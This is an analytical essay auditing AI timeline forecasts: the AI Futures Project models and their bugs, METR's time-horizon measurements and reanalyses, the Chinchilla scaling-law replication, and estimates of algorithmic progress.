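Only part of this change was a response to events. Of the year attributed to new parameters, 0.6 years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. Most of the rest came from reconsidering how AI research works.

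The two-year item contains the faults that a code audit might have caught. One was that the old model ignored diminishing returns to software research. Suppose research output must double each time software efficiency doubles to keep improvement at the same pace. If AI then doubles research output permanently, software improves twice as fast at first, but the pace gradually returns to normal, and software ends up only twice as efficient as it would have been. If efficiency normally grows fivefold a year, that is a one-off gain of about five months. In the old model, the same doubling added an extra year of software progress every year. The authors write that they had not realised they were assuming this.

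The other fault was in the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before the milestone. In the old model, an AI halfway there, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, provided half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If today's AI sped up research by 1.1x and a superhuman coder would speed it up by 10x, the halfway AI would speed it up by 3.3x. The new model gives much lower intermediate values. About half of that difference came from a bug in the old interpolation, and the rest from an assumption that the authors now consider too optimistic. The difference explains only part of a two-year delay, so the bug accounts for less than a year of it.

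Lifland's own forecast changed less than the model's because his earlier forecast already allowed for unknown mistakes. In December 2025, his median for Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, was mid-2032.

### Who found what

Outsiders and authors found different kinds of fault.

| Fault | Found by | Known effect on the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting time horizon hardly matters | A Reddit user, then titotal | None published |
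| Graph did not come from the model | Titotal | None |
| RE-Bench fit not used in the code | Titotal | None |
| Speed-up formula implausible when run backwards | Titotal | None published |
| No diminishing returns to research | Apparently the authors | Part of about 2 years |
| Interpolation bug | Apparently the authors | Less than 1 year |
| New model too sensitive to one time horizon parameter | Thomas Kwa | From 2028 to 2049 |

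"Apparently" is needed because the December post reports both faults without crediting anyone outside the project or saying when they were found. Lifland's quiet update in June had already added a stock of past research to the speed-up calculation, so he may have noticed by then that diminishing returns were missing.

The authors themselves reported the faults that were shown to move the date. But titotal's audit was still important, because it tested the right part of the model by running the speed-up formula backwards, and the model failed. The test showed that something was wrong there but didn't identify the fault. The authors had the knowledge to find it but did not follow it up in their reply. They say hundreds of people had commented on *AI 2027* before publication, though some read only parts of it.

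### Kwa's eight parameters

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who later estimated coding uplift from Anthropic's code output, tried a different kind of check. Kwa had written a summary of the AI Futures Model and found it very complex, with 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes a version with eight, which took Kwa about 15 hours to build and write up. Its central equation is:

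rate of software improvement = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and S is software efficiency. The fraction of research tasks that AI can do, f, rises along a logistic curve as effective compute grows. People do only the remaining tasks, so automating half the tasks doubles their effective labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponent β represents diminishing returns, which the 2025 model lacked.

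Kwa made several deliberately conservative choices. Automation approaches but never reaches 100%, and the model does not treat research taste as a separate skill or use time horizons. The median date for 99% automation was still 2032, although the note gives "late 2032" in its introduction and "mid-2032" in its results. Kwa warns against putting much weight on exact dates, so the difference hardly matters, but someone re-running the public notebook would want to know which to expect.

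Kwa's sensitivity analysis found that β and the speed at which capability turns into automation affect the forecast date most. The share of research that depends on labour, α, has surprisingly little effect. Kwa's range for α is about 0.1 to 0.35, so a hundredfold increase in human labour raises research output only 1.6 to 5 times. Growth in computing power drives much of the progress whatever the value of α.

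In the full AI Futures Model, one parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Kwa found that changing it could move the date for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter plays the same role as the 10% that titotal had criticized eight months earlier. The authors had since given it a range, but nobody had found a good way to measure it. Kokotajlo had tried a milder version of Kwa's test in December. When he assumed purely exponential growth and left everything else unchanged, his date moved five years later, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to four months, the date moved earlier, to 2030.

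Kwa concluded that the original model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because Kwa took the parameter ranges from other timeline models and from asking around. Kwa also considered a hindcast but decided it probably wasn't feasible, because the main effect in the model is AI doing AI research, and AI did very little of that before 2025. Titotal's backward run suggests a weaker test that is still possible, which is to check that a model doesn't imply large speed-ups in years when there were hardly any.

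### Revisions during 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The December post had given Lifland's median as mid-2032.) Because of new data from METR, both shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought Automated Coder would require from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

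*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. Without grouping the predictions by category, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered these a worse indicator. They raised their estimate to 75% in July, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90% after removing some older predictions from the comparison. At 75%, the scenario's date for Automated Coder becomes mid-2027.

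The August update changed the model more than it changed the forecasts. The authors could now use coding uplift or revenue, as well as the time horizon trend, to set the effective compute that Automated Coder requires, and each author chose weights for combining the three methods. The uplift method uses today's uplift and its doubling time to calculate how quickly coding tasks are becoming automatable, then finds the point at which AI could do all of them. The revenue method uses the past trend that the leading AI company's revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, along with the authors' guess of how much revenue a company would have when it reached Automated Coder.

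They also corrected an approximation in the code. The model had assumed that present progress was about as fast as it would be if people did all the research. As AI began to contribute, this assumption led the model to underestimate the growth in effective compute behind today's gains, and so to forecast Automated Coder too early. A further change delayed the effect of new software improvements until they had gone through a training run, which slowed the later stages.

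The most important change for scoring the forecasts is that, since August, they have been conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the AI Futures Project had not been clear about whether it was forecasting when milestones would happen or when they would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, while some of the authors assumed they did not. The authors have since edited the older materials to match the new condition. Because of the change, forecasts from before and after August are not strictly comparable, and if a government imposes a slowdown, a missed date will no longer count against the forecast.

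### The model's miss in November

In the latest update, of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for AI that replaces human researchers to 2027, after METR estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing. They acknowledge that the AI Futures Model was wrong, since it had given so little probability to AI speeding up progress 1.7-fold by then. They list several possible reasons but reach no firm conclusion.

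Kwa's simpler model is also hard to reconcile with the same number. Even at the top of Kwa's range for α, automation can speed up progress 1.7-fold only if AI is already doing about 78% of research tasks. In January, Kwa estimated that share at 25% to 50%. Either the share rose very quickly in ten months, or both models omit some way in which AI helps research, or METR's estimate is too high.

The forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which is a legitimate way to update on evidence. But few of the runs had a speed-up that large, so the new forecast depends on the tails of distributions that the forecasters had set mostly by judgement. When they also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast dates became later. Simpler extrapolations from research taste, staff surveys and the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out gave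 dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these extrapolations rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's accounts of its own work, so they are not fully independent.

METR's report also changed other people's forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among those who revised their views, along with many sceptics who did not. If several people revise their forecasts because of the same partly redacted report, their agreement afterwards adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

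The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings before having second thoughts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to how the AI Futures Model gets from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that beats experts at virtually everything. The model treats this step as one more research milestone. People who expect the step to take longer usually think it depends on things like collecting data in other fields, and METR's report has no evidence about that. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration.

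Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the original scenario with figures OpenAI and Google had released on AI's performance in their internal work. At 80% success, the time horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. This gap is a problem for using METR's benchmark to predict when AI can do real work, as the 2025 model did. It doesn't directly test whether the benchmark trend continued, because the scenario's curve extrapolated the benchmark, and real research tasks are messier than the benchmark's.

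### What re-running the code would miss

| Item | April 2025 model | AI Futures Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Public, about 300 lines | A website that runs the model with the user's own parameters |
| Parameter sources | METR's trend and the forecasters' estimates | The same, plus surveys and revenue; many are intuitive guesses |
| Data | METR's published results | METR's results, with some private information |
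| Version history | An unannounced update in June 2025 | Dated posts that list the changes |
| Uncertainty | Random draws, but two key parameters fixed at first | Random draws for each author's parameters |
| Published reviews | Titotal's audit and the authors' reply | Kwa's summary and simplified model, and later essays |
| Judgemental adjustments | An overall forecast with little explanation | Each author describes the main ones |

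The AI Futures Model is easier to follow than the AI 2027 model, mainly because its developers now explain what they change and why. But even a perfect reproduction of the code would leave out much of what determines the published forecast date.

The forecasters also apply judgement after the model has run. In December 2025 Lifland moved the model's median for Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the median but widened the range in both directions, and mentioned private information that pushed him towards earlier dates. An auditor can see the size of these changes and read the reasons, but can't examine the private information. In a reply to a reader, an AI Futures Project author guessed that the biggest difference between Lifland and Kokotajlo outside the model was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where coding agents were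 heading.

Other judgements enter the model as parameters, where they are harder to notice. When Kokotajlo lowered the required time horizon from three years to one, he removed about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, this shortens the forecast by roughly half a year, before any effect from superexponential growth or automation. Anyone who runs the code with the new value will reproduce the published answer exactly, but the calculation won't show that he changed the value because a new AI model impressed him.

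It also matters whether the forecaster chose the inputs after seeing the output. Suppose a forecaster tries three values for a doubling time, gets 2027, 2029 and 2034, and keeps the value that gives 2029 because that date seems about right. The published file contains only that value and a reasonable justification for it. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the justification, and would have found nothing wrong with the other two values either. The auditor could detect the selection only from a record of the rejected values, or of what the forecaster expected before running the model.

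Lifland's look at the simple uplift model's results before the August update was a mild case of this. Kokotajlo says he guessed his parameters before calculating the results, but he had been working with earlier versions of the model for more than a year and probably had a fair idea of which values would lead to 2028.

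## METR's time horizon measurements

Both of the AI Futures Project's models used METR's time horizons as an input, so errors in the horizons affect the forecast dates. METR estimates time horizons with a statistical model rather than measuring them directly. That model has its own assumptions, and METR has already had to correct a mistake in it.

### From pass rates to hours

METR's suite had 228 tasks for most of 2026, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from about a second to 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times. METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for each of those.

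Each AI then attempts every task six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, while *h* and β are chosen separately for each AI to fit its results as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives:

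80% time horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon *h* is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 and about 1.2 hours when β is 0.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is close to the second case, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes.

A two-hour time horizon means that an AI is expected to pass about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but it may pass some of those tasks every time and fail others every time. METR examined the results of OpenAI's GPT-5, which then had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts at one task therefore add less information than independent attempts would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*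 (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that an AI's attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time. A close variant of METR's model, which treats the attempts as independent, predicts about 60%.

### What outsiders can recheck

| Item | METR's time horizons |
| --- | --- |
| Code | The analysis code is public |
| Parameter sources | Timed human attempts for most tasks, estimates for the rest |
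| Data | Task lengths and AI results are public; 194 of the 228 tasks are private |
| Version history | Two numbered versions of the suite and a dated log of updates |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals, often a factor of two or more in each direction |
| Published reviews | METR's own robustness tests and several outside reanalyses |
| Judgemental adjustments | Staff review suspected cheating and change scores where needed |

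Anyone can download the results and refit the curves, but nobody outside METR can repeat the full measurement without the private tasks. METR keeps them private because an AI trained on a published solution could pass the task from memory, which would lengthen its measured horizon without making it more capable. When METR tests an open-weight model through an outside provider, it requires that the provider keep no record of the prompts.

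This protection also prevents outsiders from checking whether a task's instructions make sense or its scoring program works. In January 2026 METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and updated 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, AIs could easily cheat, or the scoring was wrong.

### The penalty that flattened the curves

METR corrected its mistake on 3 March 2026. The program was supposed to find the *h* and β that made the observed results most likely, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β². Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop fitted numbers from becoming extreme, but here it made every curve a little too shallow.

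For a strong AI, most of the data comes from tasks it usually passes, which determine the upper part of the curve. A shallower curve falls from there to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. In the 12-hour example, suppose the data fix the 80% horizon at 1.2 hours. If β were 0.7 rather than 0.6, the 50% horizon would be under 9 hours instead of 12. For weak AIs, which fail most tasks, a shallower curve makes the 50% horizon too short.

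The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Alexander Barry described the mistake in a research note for METR but didn't say who found it. The analysis code was already public, so an outsider could have found the mistake, but only by reading the code or trying another method. The effect on a forecast is modest, because a 20% fall is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks at the pace METR has measured since 2023.

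### Other ways to fit the same data

Finding one mistake made Barry wonder how much other choices mattered. The note focuses on Opus 4.6, which was then the strongest model METR had measured and so had the fewest tasks it could not complete.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| None, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a pass | about 9 h |
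| Same slope for every AI | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjust for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because improving the AI's record shortens its 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. Removing those failures steepens the curve and nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

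The noise adjustment is the least certain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are more likely than others to have been overestimated, so the best AIs' time horizons are probably overstated. To gauge the effect, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Adding as much noise as the data already contain increased the horizon by between 0% and 150%, so the adjusted figure is only a rough guide.

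Barry's explanation for Opus 4.6's result on private tasks, that a few tasks can greatly affect one model's result, seems the most likely. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, the research engineering tasks also used in the AI 2027 model. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every one. The result could also mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar problems elsewhere, and most other models' 50% horizons moved by only 5% to 10%. It is still uncomfortable that a handful of tasks could account for nearly five of the twelve hours.

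Most of these alternatives fall within METR's 95% interval, but that interval is very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Understanding AI quotes David Rein, also of METR, as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

### Outside reanalyses

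The LessWrong user shash42 had made a similar complaint in *How to game the METR plot* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve. Shash42 objected to drawing conclusions about AGI timelines or the race between the US and China from 14 samples. The criticism of the fit is right, but the estimate for this model proved fairly stable, rising from 56 minutes to 60 when METR enlarged the task suite.

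Gus Hamilton tried a Weibull curve, which statisticians use to model lifetimes. It treats an AI's failure at a task as a death and gives the probability that the AI survives to the end. Barry included it in the comparison and found that it predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about as well as METR's logistic curve, but both did worse than a logistic curve with one slope shared by all AIs. Working back from Barry's noise-adjusted figures gives Opus 4.6 a Weibull horizon of about 11 hours at 50% success and just under 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, so switching to the Weibull curve changes very little at those two success rates.

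*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, reports a much more dramatic result. It measures AIs against METR's human baseliners instead of a fixed success rate. On this measure, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, and Claude's is more than 800,000 years of non-stop work. One commenter thought the trend too inconsistent to trust, while another found it narrowly statistically significant for a series of OpenAI models (p ≈ 0.04). The first commenter also asked what a 50% chance of success at a year-long task would mean for a hired human, and whether someone who failed would have succeeded with ten years. Another objection was that Claude's figure is due mainly to surprisingly poor results on some tasks well below the supposed horizon. This is an extreme case of the same flattening problem, and the figure is clearly not a realistic estimate of what Claude can do.

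In a more careful reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the shape of the relationship from METR's public results for 26 AIs and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for an AI. Improving an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

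They tested their models on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and both models scored better than the baseline on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, including GPT-4o. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the new method doesn't settle how capable Opus 4.6 was. They also assumed that the tasks represent real work and that human time means the same thing across tasks, which many of METR's critics dispute.

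They also estimated each AI's general ability on the suite without converting it into human time, then rescaled the scores to compare them with METR's horizons. The two sets matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore rank AIs well by ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026) published the most direct test of the growth rate, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which dropped the assumption that METR knows each task's human time exactly. The code was written almost entirely by AI and is published for others to check. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed far more. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its timings, so a task that half the people fail looks no longer than one that everyone finishes. Accounting for those failures raised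 horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Barry's noise adjustment lowered them. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Such errors can be large without changing the growth rate. If every task takes 1.5 times as long as METR thinks, every AI's horizon rises by the same factor, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up but keeps its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. One possible cause, according to ErnestScribbler, is that METR assigned stronger baseliners to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. Testing this requires information about the baseliners, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

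### Version 1.1 and the growth rate

Reanalysing the same data can't show how the results would change with different tasks. METR provided a partial test in January 2026, when it replaced its original task suite. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the changes, which added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31.

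METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The trend became steeper because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones.

| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
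| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. In the second row, the doubling time falls by about a fifth, more than in any of ErnestScribbler's variations. METR suspects that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It changed its testing software at the same time, but attributes relatively little of the change in results to that.

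A forecast that extrapolates time horizons depends more on which years are used to fit the trend than on whether Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours or 12. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. On version 1.1's figures, that is about 24 months at the rate since 2019, 16 months at the rate since 2023, and 11 months at the rate since 2024. Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, which takes three to six and a half months.

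The finding of rapid growth holds up under all of these checks, and it has some support from outside METR's suite. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis of the version 1.1 data, estimates recent growth at about 10x a year, up from 3x before 2024, and notes that Epoch AI's composite index of benchmarks also began rising roughly twice as fast in early 2024. Individual horizons for the strongest models are reliable only as rough magnitudes, and small differences between neighbouring models mean very little.

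It is harder to tell whether growth is exponential or faster. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date, but that comparison stopped at March 2025. The later speed-up could be a switch to a steeper exponential or the start of superexponential growth. The statistician Jonas Moss has argued that METR's data can't distinguish between the possible trajectories. The AI Futures Project's dates depend heavily on whether growth is superexponential, so a reliable doubling time is less useful for estimating them than it might seem.

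The trend also describes a narrow kind of work. In a note for METR, Kwa reports that horizons are about as long in mathematics as in software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an AI's success rate on SWE-Lancer, another set of software jobs. Kwa had no explanation for the lack of correlation, which you would expect to see because longer jobs should generally pay more.

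### Running out of tasks

According to METR, the enlarged task suite was already nearly saturated by February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When an AI passes almost every task, its results don't constrain the lower part of its fitted success curve, so refitting cannot recover the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

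METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, with results from longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. METR's original doubling time was seven months, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the original plot, which could lead readers to compare the new rate with the wrong number.

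Estimates of human completion time are less reliable for longer tasks, because paying several professionals to spend a week or more on each one is slow and expensive. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the roughly linear relationship between human time and AI difficulty may not hold for longer tasks. The relationship could flatten again beyond 30 hours, where a small gain in ability would look like a huge jump in the horizon.

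Some of the new tasks have no automatic scoring. In one, AIs designed evaluations for METR's researchers to mark, and according to Newsroom America, the researchers did not consider any of them useful. The best recent attempts were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These tasks are probably closer to real research than a coding problem with a test. But to verify the scores, a checker would need METR's code, the AIs' designs and a second panel of experts to mark those designs.

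## Scaling laws and algorithmic progress: estimates that several models share

METR's time horizons matter mainly to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Many more timeline models use two other estimates: the scaling law, which relates a language model's quality to its size and the amount of data it learned from, and the rate of algorithmic progress. Outsiders found a clear mistake in the best-known scaling law, but it has probably had little effect on forecast dates. The rate of algorithmic progress is far less certain than it appears in most models that use it, and it can move their forecast dates by years.

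### Rebuilding Chinchilla from a figure

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so for a fixed number of operations, a larger model has to be trained on less data. The formula gives the combination of N and D with the lowest loss.

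Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the split between model size and data. Two led them to conclude that size and data should grow at the same rate, and they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on about 20 tokens per weight. The third method, fitting the formula above, implied about 70 tokens per weight.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the odd result. They didn't have the original data, so they took a scatter plot from the original paper's PDF, converted it to a vector file, and read off each point's position and colour. The position gave a model's size and training computation, and the colour gave its loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs this way, dropped five outliers and fitted the formula again.

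| Constant | As printed | Before rounding | Refitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The printed and refitted formulas predict almost the same loss for Chinchilla itself, 1.94 and 1.97, but give different estimates of how far the loss would fall with more data. Limited data adds 0.16 to the loss in the printed formula and 0.08 in the refitted one, which is why the printed formula implies training on so many more tokens.

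The published confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent that governs how model size should grow with computation between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. (There is a slip in their own working, which multiplies 240 by 2,116. The answer they give is 240 times 2,500.)

After the first version of the critique appeared, one of Chinchilla's lead authors explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before reaching the best fit. It also stopped early in every repetition used to calculate the confidence intervals, so the estimates hardly moved from their starting values and looked very precise. The paper also rounded its constants, which added further error. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded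 values in comments in the paper's source file. Printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 raises the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset of 10¹¹ tokens.

The refitted formula still supports the original practical advice. It recommends about 20 tokens per weight, in line with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself, though the plausible range at 10²⁶ operations is 4 to 40. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis against various perturbations and also confirmed the advice. Checks have continued, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the second of the three methods.

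In an earlier scaling law, published in 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended spending most extra computation on larger models. GPT-3, for instance, was trained on about 1.7 tokens per weight. Two papers from 2024, by Porian and colleagues and by Pearce and Song, traced most of the disagreement between the two laws to details of Kaplan's experiments. Kaplan's team used small models, didn't count the weights that encode the vocabulary, and gave every model the same length of warm-up at the start of training.

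*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) still uses the faulty printed constants, which are rounded, to calculate how much computation developers saved by switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's, although it cites the replication elsewhere. It gets a saving of 3.7x at the scale of 2023, while the refitted constants give about 2.4x. Using the refitted constants shouldn't change the paper's overall estimate of algorithmic progress, because the paper divides the same factor out of another step, but some of that progress would be attributed to a different innovation.

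### From AlexNet to language models

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, so researchers usually measure how much AI has improved, subtract what extra computation explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms. The estimate therefore also includes anything else that improves results, such as better training data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the way economists measure productivity.

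Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study, the main source for Cotra's overly slow rate, measured algorithmic progress in an unusually direct way. They retrained a series of public image classifiers and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months and efficiency grew 1.7x a year.

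Astral Codex Ten attributes the low figure to AlexNet being an easy target, and says the apparent rate varies tenfold between easy and hard ones. The evidence seems to come from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which estimates a halving time of 7.7 months for classifiers with 60% accuracy, 5.4 months at 84%, and 0.67 months at 88%. The last figure would mean progress of about 250,000x a year, which is too fast to take literally. Without it, the choice of target matters less than the method, because even near AlexNet's accuracy of about 63%, Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time is about half of Hernandez and Brown's.

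For language models, most forecasters use Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study from Epoch AI and MIT. Instead of retraining anything, Ho and colleagues collected published results for 231 models on three standard collections of text. They borrowed the shape of the Chinchilla formula but estimated their own constants, so the fitting mistake did not carry over. They then assumed that better algorithms work like extra weights and extra data, growing by a fixed percentage each year:

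effective data = D × e^(rate × years)

The same expression applies to weights. The preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is 2.7x per year (1.8x to 6.3x), which people usually round to 3x.

Ho and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their estimate. Algorithms and computation improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The yearly gains in the use of weights and the use of data were statistically significant only when combined. Their rate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain as large as 10,000 times.

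The economist Parker Whitfill raises a more serious problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The method assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms in a given year. If developers with better algorithms use less data because they need less, models trained on a lot of data would tend to have worse algorithms. Data would then look less useful than it is, and the fit would attribute gains from data to the passage of time. If developers with better algorithms use more data, the bias runs the other way.

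Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give an exponent for data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill suggests that their estimated rate of algorithmic progress may be nine times too high, which would reduce it from 2.7x a year to about 1.1x. The scaling law mistake affects this comparison because 0.37 is the refitted value of β. Whitfill also credits that value to Hoffmann and colleagues, but their published value would make the factor seven. Both factors are only suggestive. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the range of model sizes in their data, and Whitfill agrees that the estimates could differ for many reasons.

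### Progress that depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000x gain by experiment. They removed individual improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more computation it needed. Most improvements cut the computation needed by a factor of less than 2. Adding all the improvements to an LSTM, the type of network that the transformer replaced after 2017, gave a gain of 7.9x, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7x.

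They found the missing progress when they trained models of several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to 2023 levels of computation gave a total gain of 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and the switch to Chinchilla scaling.

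If that is right, measured algorithmic progress can continue after people stop inventing algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose algorithmic quality, A, stays at 100 while training computation, T, rises from 10 to 100. The usual method estimates algorithmic quality by dividing capability by T. When T is 10, capability is 100, so the estimate is 10. When T is 100, capability is 10,000, so the estimate is 100. The method therefore shows tenfold algorithmic progress even though the algorithms haven't changed.

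The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture of experts, which they treat as a constant 2x gain. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites evidence that even the gain from mixture of experts increases with scale, in which case the concentration is stronger than Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

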